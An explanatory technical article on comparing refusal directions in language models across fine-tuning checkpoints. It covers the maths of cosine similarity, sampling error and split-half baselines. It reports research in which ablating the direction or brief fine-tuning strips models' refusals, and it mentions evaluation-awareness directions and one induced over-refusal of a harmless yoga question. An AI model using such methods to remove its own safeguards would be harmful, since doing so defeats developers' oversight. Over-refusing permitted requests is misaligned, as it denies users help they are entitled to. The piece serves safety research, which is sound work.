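# Cosine similarity between refusal directions before and after fine-tuning

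## How a refusal direction is extracted and compared across checkpoints

A refusal direction is a vector inside a language model that captures the difference between the model's internal responses to harmful and harmless requests, and that affects whether the model declines to answer. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Researchers extract the refusal direction before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new task, and compute the cosine similarity between the two directions. Many interpret the result as a measure of how much of the model's safety training has survived.

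### Safety training and fine-tuning

A chat model begins as a pretrained base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and to refuse requests for things like malware or threats. The usual methods are instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's judgements of its answers. The resulting safety-trained chat model is the "original model" in before-and-after comparisons. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights from one point in training.

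Fine-tuning has two common forms. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the existing weights and trains a correction to them that has far fewer free parameters.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. They then fine-tuned both models for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Deliberately harmful data worked much faster, with ten examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

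Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured it by attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. Full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the rate was 2.4% after training on 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. The full fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because Guo and colleagues trained for five passes at a higher learning rate than Qi and colleagues had used on Alpaca, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. The 5,000-example LoRA run is clearer evidence of lost refusal because MMLU fell only to 65.3%. The effect is not limited to Alpaca, since *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics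 problems.

Tests like these show that refusal has weakened, but not what changed inside the model. Examining the refusal direction is one way to try to find out.

### The difference of means

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Every layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer and token is called an activation. In Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

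To extract a direction, a researcher runs the model on *n* harmful and *n* harmless prompts, records the activation at the same layer and token position each time, averages within each set, and subtracts:

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in \text{harmful}} \mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in \text{harmless}} \mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation for prompt *x* at layer *l* and token position *i*. The vector $\mathbf{r}$ is the difference of means. Its length is the distance between the two averages, and it points along the line that connects them. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to any single prompt and leaves what distinguishes the two sets as a whole, which may include differences other than harmfulness.

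Before computing the cosine similarity, a researcher has to choose the prompt sets, their size, the layer and the token position. Most later work starts from the choices that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They used 128 harmful instructions from three existing safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used 256 pairs. Any such sample adds error to the result, a problem that *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) discusses at length.

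Arditi and colleagues took candidate directions from the fixed formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the model's response, where the model has processed the whole request but has not started to respond. They computed one candidate vector for every layer and token position in this span, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of validation prompts while changing little else. The selected layer and position varied by model. In Llama-2 7B, the best direction was at the last token in layer 14 of 32, in Llama-3 8B at the fifth token from the end in layer 12 of 32, and in Qwen 72B at the last token in layer 62 of 80.

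This selection step is difficult to apply after fine-tuning, which can shift the layer and token position at which the search finds its direction, as *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes. A researcher who keeps the original site may be examining one that the fine-tuned model no longer uses for refusal. If the researcher instead selects the best site in each checkpoint, the vectors may come from different layers, and the comparison then mixes the effect of training with the effect of depth. The search also ranks candidate directions by how much removing them reduces refusal, which is hard to measure in a checkpoint that has already stopped refusing. Studies of fine-tuning therefore tend to skip the search. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) took the difference of means at the final token in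 every layer and normalised it. This makes checkpoints easy to compare, but it doesn't test whether the resulting "refusal direction" still affects refusal in the fine-tuned model.

### What happened when Arditi and colleagues removed or added the direction

Researchers had already applied the difference of means to harmful prompts before 2024. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the post that previewed their paper, Arditi and colleagues credit Zou and colleagues, who in 2023 extracted "harmfulness" directions from the chat model Vicuna 13B. Those directions still classified prompts correctly when an added string of text had got the model to comply, an early sign that harmfulness and refusal can be separate directions. Arditi and colleagues added a large-scale causal test of refusal, in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

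Experimenters test the direction in two ways. Directional ablation removes only the component of each activation along the direction while the model runs. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on that component. Activation addition adds the direction vector to the activations while the model processes harmless requests. If the model starts refusing them, the vector is enough to trigger refusal.

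Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench test set. Ablating the refusal direction reduced refusal across the 13 models. For Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 0.97 to 0.15. These figures differ because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one ablated model explained that the Earth is round. Adding the direction had the opposite effect and led Gemma 7B to decline to list the physical benefits of yoga on the ground that such information could be dangerous. Scores on most general benchmarks hardly changed under ablation, so the loss of refusal was not a result of general damage to the models.

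This is good evidence that the direction matters for refusal in those 13 models, but weaker evidence about what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues wrote that its meaning remained unclear and that it might stand for "harm" or "danger". They also compared the refusal directions of four chat models with activations from the corresponding pretrained base models, which do not refuse harmful requests. The base models' activations lined up with the direction on harmful prompts and not on harmless ones, much as in the chat models, so a model can evidently have the direction without refusing harmful requests.

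They also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B with LoRA on 243 pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers, and the refusal score fell to 0.00. Ablation and fine-tuning thus produced nearly the same behaviour. But the ablation result does not show whether fine-tuning reduced refusal by changing the direction or in some other way. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after fine-tuning can help answer that.

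### The cosine between two checkpoints

Write $\mathbf{r}_0$ for the direction in the original model and $\mathbf{r}_t$ for the one re-extracted from a fine-tuned checkpoint, with the same prompts, layer and token position. The score is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{r}_0 \cdot \mathbf{r}_t}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_0 \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{r}_t \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, sums the products, and divides by both vectors' lengths, so it compares only their directions. Two checkpoints can therefore score 1 even if harmful and harmless prompts lie ten times closer together in one than in the other. Partly for this reason, Nguyen and colleagues report length separately. They divide it by the average size of the activations at each layer because activations grow as they pass through the network.

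Du and colleagues computed this cosine for models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families over ten passes of training on reasoning problems and general dialogue. In all of them, the direction moved steadily away from its starting point and changed most sharply in the first pass. The drift grew with depth in the Llama models but was greatest in the middle layers in Qwen, so a single cosine reported for a whole model depends on the layer chosen.

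An invented example in three dimensions, instead of 4,096, makes the arithmetic visible.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation, harmful prompts | (4, 2, 4) | (2, 3, 2) |
| Mean activation, harmless prompts | (2, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Difference of means | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Length of the difference | 3 | 3 |
| Projection of harmful mean on the old direction | 6 | 3.67 |
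| Projection of harmless mean on the old direction | 3 | 1 |

Multiplying the two differences entry by entry gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Dividing by 3 × 3 gives a cosine of 0.89, or an angle of about 27 degrees.

The last two rows of the table belong to a different measurement, one that is easy to confuse with the cosine. Here the researcher extracts nothing new. The old direction stays fixed, and the question is how far the fine-tuned model's activations extend along it:

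$$p(x) = \frac{\mathbf{r}_0}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_0 \rVert} \cdot \mathbf{h}_t(x)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_t(x)$ is the fine-tuned checkpoint's activation for prompt *x*. This quantity is the projection. In the example, harmful prompts projected to 6 before fine-tuning and project to 3.67 after it, which is closer to where *harmless* prompts used to sit (3) than to their own former place. The cosine of 0.89 gives no hint of this.

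In the fine-tuned checkpoint, the gap between the harmful and harmless projections onto the old direction is 3.67 − 1 = 2.67. This gap always equals the length of the new difference times the cosine, which here is 3 × 0.89. The cosine and the length together therefore determine how far apart the two groups lie along the old direction, but not where they lie along it. Adding the same vector to both fine-tuned means could move the projections anywhere along that direction while leaving the cosine at 0.89.

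Du and colleagues track drift with the cosine and use projections in their proposed remedy, a training method called ProCon. It penalises the model whenever a training example's projection on the old direction departs from its value before fine-tuning.

### What people infer from the score

A high cosine is often taken to mean that safety is intact. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which presents a defence called SafeHold for models that learn to write code, is a recent example. Harmful fine-tuning turned the harmfulness direction by an average of 54.4 degrees from its position in the original model without SafeHold and 20.4 degrees with it, which correspond to cosines of about 0.58 and 0.94. The paper offers the smaller angle as evidence that safety survived, and also reports the probability that the model opens its answer with a refusal. That probability was between 0.52 and 0.92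 before fine-tuning, and afterwards was between 0.03 and 0.07 without SafeHold and between 0.34 and 0.77 with it. The angle and the refusal probability agree here, but the comparison is between an undefended and a defended version of the same training. A defence that holds the whole model closer to its starting point would improve both measures whether or not either depends on the other.

The converse inference is that a low cosine means safety is damaged. Du and colleagues go further and propose that drift of the direction is one of the causes of the damage. They found that a moderate ProCon penalty reduced both the drift and the safety losses without hurting performance on the tasks the model was learning. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that the direction itself matters, because the penalty keeps the activations near their old positions along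 $\mathbf{r}_0$. Refusal might survive because harmful prompts still project where they used to, and the steadier cosine might be a by-product.

Each inference can be tested. If a high cosine means intact safety, no checkpoint should keep its direction almost unchanged and yet comply with harmful requests. If a low cosine means damage, a checkpoint whose direction has rotated far should refuse less often than the original model. Both tests also require a rough idea of which values count as high or low, and three-dimensional intuition is a poor guide to that.

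## What a cosine of 0.7 or 0.99 means in thousands of dimensions

In three dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, so half of all random pairs score above 0.5 or below −0.5. In the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama-3 8B activation, almost every random pair scores within 0.05 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore ordinary in three dimensions and practically impossible by chance in 4,096. The angle is about 73 degrees in both cases, so two directions can score far above chance and still be far apart.

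### The cosine of two random directions

Two assumptions make the arithmetic simple, though neither holds in practice: a researcher knows both directions exactly, with no error from a limited sample of prompts, and activations vary equally in every dimension.

Take a fixed unit vector and a second unit vector **u** that points in a random direction. Rotating the axes changes no angles, so let the first axis run along the fixed vector. The cosine is then just the first coordinate of **u**. This coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero. Because **u** has length 1, its *d* squared coordinates add up to 1, and because no axis is special, each has the same expected value:

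$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = \mathbb{E}[u_1^2] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \text{standard deviation of } \cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For *d* = 4,096 the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations above zero.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, compared a random direction with three extracted ones, including the refusal direction, in Llama-3.1-8B (4,096 dimensions) and Qwen2.5-7B (3,584 dimensions). All six cosines lay between −0.042 and 0.015. Zhong and Li also compared the refusal direction with a "compliant persona" direction, which they extracted by contrasting prompts that evoke a compliant character with prompts that evoke the opposite. Those cosines were −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen, about 12 and 17 standard deviations from zero, which is too far to be chance. The paper still calls the two directions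 approximately orthogonal, which is reasonable because the angles between them are 100 and 106 degrees.

The formula applies when at least one of the vectors is random in this sense. Two directions extracted from real activations can have a cosine well above 0.016 without being related, because activations vary far more along some directions than others.

### From a cosine to an angle

Any two vectors lie in a single plane, so a cosine corresponds to the same angle in 4,096 dimensions as on a sheet of paper. The new unit vector splits into a part along the old direction and a part perpendicular to it:

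$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}_t = \cos\theta \,\hat{\mathbf{r}}_0 + \sin\theta \,\mathbf{w}$$

Here **w** is a unit vector at right angles to the old direction. The part of the new direction along the old one has length cos θ, and the part along **w** has length sin θ. By Pythagoras, the squares of these lengths add up to 1.

| Cosine | Angle | Length outside the old direction | Share of squared length outside |
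|---|---|---|---|
| 0.996 | 5.1° | 0.09 | 0.8% |
| 0.976 | 12.6° | 0.22 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 0.44 | 19% |
| 0.72 | 43.9° | 0.69 | 48% |
| 0.58 | 54.5° | 0.81 | 66% |

These values come from published comparisons, except for 0.9, which is a round figure. According to *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of Llama-2-7B before and after quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. The value of 0.58 is the average for harmful fine-tuning without the SafeHold defence.

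The other two come from *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026). They trained Mistral-7B with LoRA on three tasks in turn (writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions) and averaged the results over three task orders. Training on the tasks alone left a cosine of 0.737 with the original refusal direction. Mixing in 500 safety examples and training the model to reproduce the answers supplied with them gave 0.718. Using the same examples only to keep the model's output scores close to those of the original model (distillation) gave 0.976.

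At a cosine of 0.72, a new refusal vector of length 1 has a component of length 0.72 along the old direction and one of length 0.69 perpendicular to it, so the direction is less intact than the score may suggest. At 0.7, the perpendicular component is already slightly longer than the other.

High scores are harder to read because small differences in cosine near 1 correspond to large differences in angle. For small angles, cos θ is roughly 1 − θ²/2, with θ in radians, so the drop in cosine grows with the square of the angle. Falling from 1 to 0.99 takes a turn of 8.1 degrees, whereas falling from 0.5 to 0.49 takes only 0.7 degrees. A unit vector that scores 0.99 has a component of length 0.14 perpendicular to the original direction. Differences between high scores are easier to see when the scores are converted to angles. For example, 0.996 and 0.976 look almost the same, but the second angle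 is about two and a half times the first.

The cosine and the angle measure how far the direction turned but not where the outside part points, and in Llama-3 8B that part can point anywhere in 4,095 perpendicular dimensions. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's scores of 0.737 and 0.718 correspond to turns of about 43 and 44 degrees. The two fine-tuned directions would be nearly identical if both turned the same way, and 87 degrees apart if they turned opposite ways. To know which happened, we would need the cosine between the two fine-tuned checkpoints' directions.

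### Signs and averages

The sign of the cosine matters because each direction is computed by subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one. A cosine of −0.9 would mean that, after fine-tuning, harmful prompts project lower on average than harmless ones on the old direction. Du and colleagues measure drift by the absolute value of the cosine, which would make this reversal look like a turn of only 26 degrees. The absolute value suits directional ablation, since removing the component along a vector is the same as removing it along the opposite vector, but it doesn't suit activation addition, where reversing the vector shifts activations the opposite way.

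Averaging over layers loses information too. If half of a model's layers have a cosine of 1 and the other half have a cosine of 0.44, the average is 0.72, the same as if every layer had turned by 44 degrees. Real models also vary across layers, and an average would hide this variation. Nguyen and colleagues gave the same pretrained base models different kinds of safety training, including imitation of example answers and preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. In Gemma-2-9B, the refusal directions from the different methods became more similar in layers 13 to 21. The cosine between the imitation and preference versions then fell from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers.

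An average over models can also hide large differences between them. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports a mean turn of 54.4 degrees across five models. In two of them, the refusal direction turned by 72 and 69 degrees (cosines of 0.31 and 0.36), so the other three must average about 44 degrees (a cosine of 0.72). The result also depends on whether a researcher averages angles or cosines. If the direction turns by 10 degrees in one layer and 80 in another, the mean angle is 45 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.71, but the mean of the two cosines is 0.58.

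### Rotation over several rounds of fine-tuning

A model may go through several rounds of fine-tuning, and the cosine from one round to the next does not determine the total. Suppose that the first round turns the direction by an angle α and the second turns it by β. The cosine between the first and last directions is

$$\cos\theta_{\text{total}} = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta\cos\varphi$$

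where φ is the angle between the second turn and a straight continuation of the first. If each round has a cosine of 0.9, the total is 0.81 − 0.19 cos φ. When the second turn is perpendicular to the plane of the first, cos φ is zero and the cosines simply multiply, giving 0.81. If the second turn continues the first in the same plane, the angles add up to 51.7 degrees and the total is 0.62. If it undoes the first, the total is 1.

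In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are close to perpendicular, and so are two unrelated turns of the refusal direction. Multiplying the cosines from each round of fine-tuning is therefore a sensible default when the rounds have nothing in common. Repeated training on similar data could well keep turning the direction the same way, and then small turns add up much faster. Ten rounds with a cosine of 0.99 each give an overall cosine of 0.90 if every turn is perpendicular to the earlier ones, and 0.15 if every turn continues the same way in one plane.

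The final cosine also leaves the size of each step uncertain. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's 0.737 after three tasks could come from three perpendicular turns with a cosine of 0.90 each, or from three turns of 0.97 in one plane. A researcher who compared each checkpoint only with its predecessor might see 0.97 three times and conclude that little had changed. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado avoid this mistake by comparing every checkpoint with the original model, as do Du and colleagues.

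### Choosing a reference value

The random baseline tests whether two vectors are related at all. The refusal directions of an original model and its fine-tuned descendant almost certainly are, because the two checkpoints share most of what they learned and the researcher extracts both directions from the same prompts at the same layer and token position. If the harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic or wording, that difference enters both vectors, and fine-tuning may barely change it.

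The cosine can stay high even if fine-tuning removes the part of the original direction that is specific to refusal. Suppose that part accounts for 19% of the direction's squared length, and the remaining 81%, at right angles to it, reflects the topics of the prompts. If fine-tuning deleted only the refusal-specific part, the cosine would be √0.81, or 0.9, which is 58 standard deviations above chance in 4,096 dimensions.

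Directions from related checkpoints tend to have very high cosine similarity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares a different kind of direction, used to study whether models recognise that they are being tested, across the training stages of the open Olmo models. In both the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, the directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reasoning training had cosines of 0.998 or more with one another. Even the directions from the pretrained base models had cosines of 0.72 and 0.83 with those from the later stages. The cosine can also stay far above chance when the contrast used to define the direction changes. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a direction contrasting refused with answered benign requests had an average cosine of 0.39 with a reference direction contrasting refused harmful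 requests with answered benign ones.

A more useful reference value is the cosine expected if the direction had not changed. Researchers usually approximate it with the split-half cosine, which compares two estimates from separate halves of the prompts in one checkpoint. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, the refusal direction of Qwen2.5-1.5B had a cosine of 0.9647 with its counterpart after quantization to 4 bits. The split-half cosine within the quantized model was about 0.98, with a spread of 0.005, so the paper concludes that the direction had rotated. Comparison with the random baseline would not have shown this, because 0.9647 is 38 standard deviations above chance in that model's 1,536 dimensions.

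To judge whether a rotation is large for a model that has learned something new, a researcher needs a control run that teaches the same task but leaves refusal mostly unchanged. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's distillation run comes close, because the model learned all three tasks and still behaved much like the original. Its cosine of 0.976 suggests that learning the tasks does not require a large rotation, and the cosine of 0.737 from training on the tasks alone is low by comparison.

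Two more comparisons help in interpreting a cosine. One is with a checkpoint known to have lost its refusals, such as a copy of the model that the researcher has deliberately trained on harmful answers. The other is between two models that learned to refuse by different routes, such as Nguyen and colleagues' two Gemma versions. In a test that included several jailbreak methods, these versions complied with 31.0% and 0.0% of requests, compared with 72.1% for the pretrained base model. Yet the cosine between the two versions' refusal directions was as low as 0.72 in the late layers. So refusal directions can differ by 44 degrees between two models that have both become safer, though not equally safe.

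All these reference values should come from the same model, layer, prompts and kind of vector as the score under study. The kind of vector can make a large difference. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), raw activations before and after fine-tuning kept a cosine above 0.96 throughout training, but the cosine fell as low as 0.557 when a sparse autoencoder rewrote each activation as a combination of a few learned features.

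### Length and position

Better reference values cannot restore the length and position that the cosine leaves out. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report length beside the cosine, and it adds a good deal:

| Mistral-7B | Cosine with original | Length of the difference | Length × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 2.08 | 1.53 |
| Tasks and supplied safety answers | 0.718 | 2.44 | 1.75 |
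| Tasks and distillation | 0.976 | 2.92 | 2.85 |

The last column is the gap between the average projections of harmful and harmless prompts onto the old direction, calculated here from the averages over task orders. Training on the tasks alone gave a slightly higher cosine than adding the supplied safety answers, but it left a smaller gap, 53% of the original compared with 61%. Cosine and gap size therefore rank the two runs in opposite orders.

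Length and cosine still don't show where the two groups lie. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* recommends pairing any measure that ignores scale with one that doesn't. For quantized models, it proposes a regression that uses each prompt's score on the direction before quantization to predict its score afterward. If the same regression were applied to projections in a fine-tuned checkpoint, the slope would show how much the differences between prompts had shrunk, and the intercept would help show whether all the prompts had moved together.

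## How the choice and number of prompts change the score

The cosine, the length and the projections are all computed from averages over a sample of prompts, so a different sample would give different values. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed directions from 100 small random subsets of the prompts. Their cosine with a reference direction averaged 0.96 and fell as low as 0.90. The model was the same each time, so these cosines were below 1 only because the prompts differed.

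The wording of the prompts affects the score, as well as their number. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on defending against attacks that transfer between models, computes a refusal direction for Llama-3-8B from 15 harmful prompts and 10 refusal templates. Directions from reruns with different random seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.995. The lowest cosine between any two versions was 0.85, an angle of 32 degrees, and it appeared only with three templates in an alternative phrasing. A larger sample reduces random error, but it does not remove the effect of wording or of a topic the prompts share.

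### Expected agreement between two estimates

Suppose that all harmful prompts of some type have a true average activation, and all harmless prompts another. The difference between these averages is the true direction **r**, with length δ. Individual activations scatter around their class average with standard deviation σ in each of the model's *d* dimensions. A researcher samples *n* prompts from each class and obtains an estimate equal to **r** plus an error. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney works out how closely two such estimates agree:

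1. Averaging *n* activations leaves an error with variance σ²/*n* in each dimension. Subtracting one class average from the other adds their variances, which gives 2σ²/*n*.
2. Summed over *d* dimensions, the expected squared length of the error is 2*d*σ²/*n*.
3. The error has no preferred direction relative to **r**, so the expected squared length of the estimate is δ² + 2*d*σ²/*n*.
4. Two estimates from separate prompts have independent errors, which cancel on average when multiplied together. The expected inner product of the two estimates is therefore just δ².

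Dividing the inner product by the squared length gives the expected cosine between estimates from two disjoint sets of *n* prompts per class:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 2d\sigma^2/n} = \frac{1}{1 + 2/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

Here ρ is the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, and 2/κ is the squared length of the error divided by the squared length of the true direction. At κ = 2, the error is as long as the true direction, and at κ = 200 it is a tenth as long.

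The split-half cosine uses *n*/2 prompts per class for each estimate. This doubles the error variance, so the expected value becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos_{\text{split-half}}] \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}$$

The Spearman–Brown formula, 2*s*/(1 + *s*), converts a measured split-half cosine *s* to the full-size value. Substituting 1/(1 + 4/κ) for *s* gives exactly 1/(1 + 2/κ). *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) applies the same formula to recordings of brain activity.

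These results are approximate because they use the ratio of two averages instead of the average of the ratio. In Varshney's simulations of eleven settings, with κ from 0.77 to 627, the split-half formula was off by at most 0.0015.

A large number of dimensions can make the split-half cosine low even when the two classes are easy to separate. If ρ is 3 and activations follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the two class averages along the true direction would sort about 93% of prompts correctly. But in the simulation, with 512 prompts per class and 4,096 dimensions, the split-half cosine was only 0.22. The error in each dimension is small, but the 4,096 errors together form a vector longer than the true direction. The split-half cosine rose to 0.76 when ρ was 10 and to 0.97 when ρ was 30.

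### Measurements in Qwen2.5-1.5B

The formula requires ρ, which studies of refusal directions rarely report. Varshney measured it in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1,536 dimensions, using 256 harmful prompts from AdvBench (a public set of harmful requests) and 256 harmless ones from Alpaca. The values at six depths ranged from 33 to 61. The table below shows four of them, with the last column calculated here from κ.

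| Layer | ρ | κ | Split-half cosine, formula | Split-half cosine, measured | Two fresh sets of 256 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.3 | 196 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| 12 | 32.9 | 180 | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 16 | 61.3 | 627 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| 24 | 56.1 | 525 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.996 |

A split-half cosine of 0.978 corresponds to an angle of 12 degrees, and 0.994 to about 6. Each half has only 128 prompts per class, so two full runs with fresh prompts would agree more closely (last column), although Varshney describes the split-half values as the agreement between two independent runs.

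The average split-half cosine depends mainly on the total variance of the activations, so the formula can match the measurement closely, as it does here, even if the activations vary more in some dimensions than in others.

The ρ of 61 combines the separation across all 1,536 dimensions. Dividing by √*d* gives 1.57 standard deviations per dimension at layer 16 and 0.84 at layer 12. This per-dimension figure is easier to apply to models of other widths, because κ equals *n* times its square. For example, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) estimates directions for several OLMo checkpoints from 60 AdvBench prompts. With the same separation per dimension and 60 harmless prompts, directions estimated from two fresh sets of prompts would have a cosine similarity between 0.95 and 0.99.

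Sampling error lengthens the difference of means, which inflates estimates of ρ. When Varshney simulated 256 prompts per class in 2,048 dimensions, a true ρ of 3 was estimated as 5.0 and a true ρ of 0.5 as 4.0. Subtracting the expected squared error before taking the square root lowered these estimates to 2.99 and 0.44. For the Qwen measurements, the correction only lowered the estimate from 61.43 to 61.33.

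Choosing prompts carelessly can shift ρ more than that. Some Alpaca instructions refer to a passage stored in a separate field, and Varshney's first run left the passages out, so the model received requests to summarise missing texts. Removing these instructions lowered ρ at layer 4 from 40.9 to 34.3 and raised it at layer 24 from 52.5 to 56.1. Because κ depends on the square of ρ, the change at layer 4 reduced κ by about 30%, as much as discarding 30% of the prompts would have.

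### When both checkpoints process the same prompts

In most fine-tuning studies, researchers run the same prompts through the original model and the fine-tuned checkpoint, so the sampling errors in the two estimated refusal directions are related. If the harmful prompts include too many about bank fraud, both estimates will lean toward whatever represents bank fraud in each checkpoint.

Here *c* is the cosine between the two true directions, and *q* is the error overlap, which is the expected inner product of the two errors divided by the product of their typical lengths. The overlap is zero when the prompts are disjoint, but when they are shared it depends on how similarly the two checkpoints represent each prompt's specific features.

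The estimates' inner product now has two parts that survive averaging, one from the true directions and one from the errors. If κ is the same in both checkpoints, each error has a squared length of 2/κ relative to its direction, and the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c + (2/\kappa)\,q}{1 + 2/\kappa} = w\,c + (1-w)\,q, \qquad w = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + 2}$$

If the assumptions behind Varshney's formula hold and the κ values are equal, the score is a weighted average of the true cosine, *c*, and the error overlap, *q*. Noise raises the score when *q* is greater than *c* and lowers it when *q* is smaller.

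If the true cosine is 0.70, κ is 10 and the overlap is 0.95, the weight *w* is 10/12, or 0.83. The expected score is then 0.83 × 0.70 + 0.17 × 0.95, or about 0.74. With disjoint prompts, the second term is zero and the expected score is 0.58.

| Error overlap | True cosine 0.70, κ = 10 | True cosine 0.70, κ = 100 | True cosine 1, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (disjoint prompts) | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
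| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

Two studies of the same pair of checkpoints could therefore report 0.58 and 0.74 just because one used separate prompts for each checkpoint and the other used the same prompts for both. At κ = 100, the two scores would be almost the same.

The overlap of 0.95 is invented, but a researcher can estimate the real value from activations already collected. For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the class average from the activation in each checkpoint and multiplies the two remainders entry by entry. The researcher then adds up the products over all prompts and divides by the value the sum would have if the remainders matched perfectly apart from scale. Comparing raw activations instead would overstate the overlap, because they also share a large component that is the same for every prompt.

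Even without an estimate of *q*, a shared-prompt score limits how far the direction can have turned. The overlap can't exceed 1, so for an expected score *s*

$$1 - c \;\le\; (1 - s)\left(1 + \frac{2}{\kappa}\right)$$

A score of 0.99 implies a true cosine of at least 0.988 when κ = 10 and at least 0.79 when κ = 0.1. High scores on shared prompts are therefore quite informative unless κ is very small, which is another reason to report κ.

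### Quantization as a test case

Quantization changes a model less than most fine-tuning does, so it is a useful test of the method. Varshney extracted the refusal direction of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using 89 prompts per class, then repeated the extraction on copies with simulated 8-bit and 4-bit weights.

The full-precision model's split-half cosine can mislead as a reference value for the cosine between the full-precision direction and a quantized one, though it is the natural choice. Quantization shifts each activation by a constant amount plus an amount that varies from prompt to prompt. The constant part cancels in a difference of means, but the varying part adds error to the quantized model's estimate alone. A lower cosine might mean only that this estimate is noisier. Varshney therefore compared each score with the split-half cosine inside the same quantized model, averaged over 200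 random splits, and counted a direction as rotated if the score fell more than two standard deviations below that average.

| | Cosine with full precision | Split-half cosine in the quantized model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.9999 | 0.9827 | no movement detected |
| 4-bit | 0.9647 | 0.9803 | rotated |

The standard deviation for the 4-bit model was 0.0052, which put the threshold at 0.9699. The score of 0.9647 is below that threshold. The test was demanding because the split-half estimates used only about 44 prompts per class and had independent errors, while the estimates in the cross-precision comparison used all 89 and had shared errors. If the direction had not rotated, the weighted-average formula would predict a score between 0.991 and 1. For the actual score, the formula gives a true cosine between 0.964 and 0.974, which is a rotation of 13 to 15 degrees.

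*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares difference-of-means directions for two kinds of medical error. As a similar precaution, it estimates a split-half ceiling instead of assuming that two estimates of the same direction would score 1.

### What a published 0.996 can support

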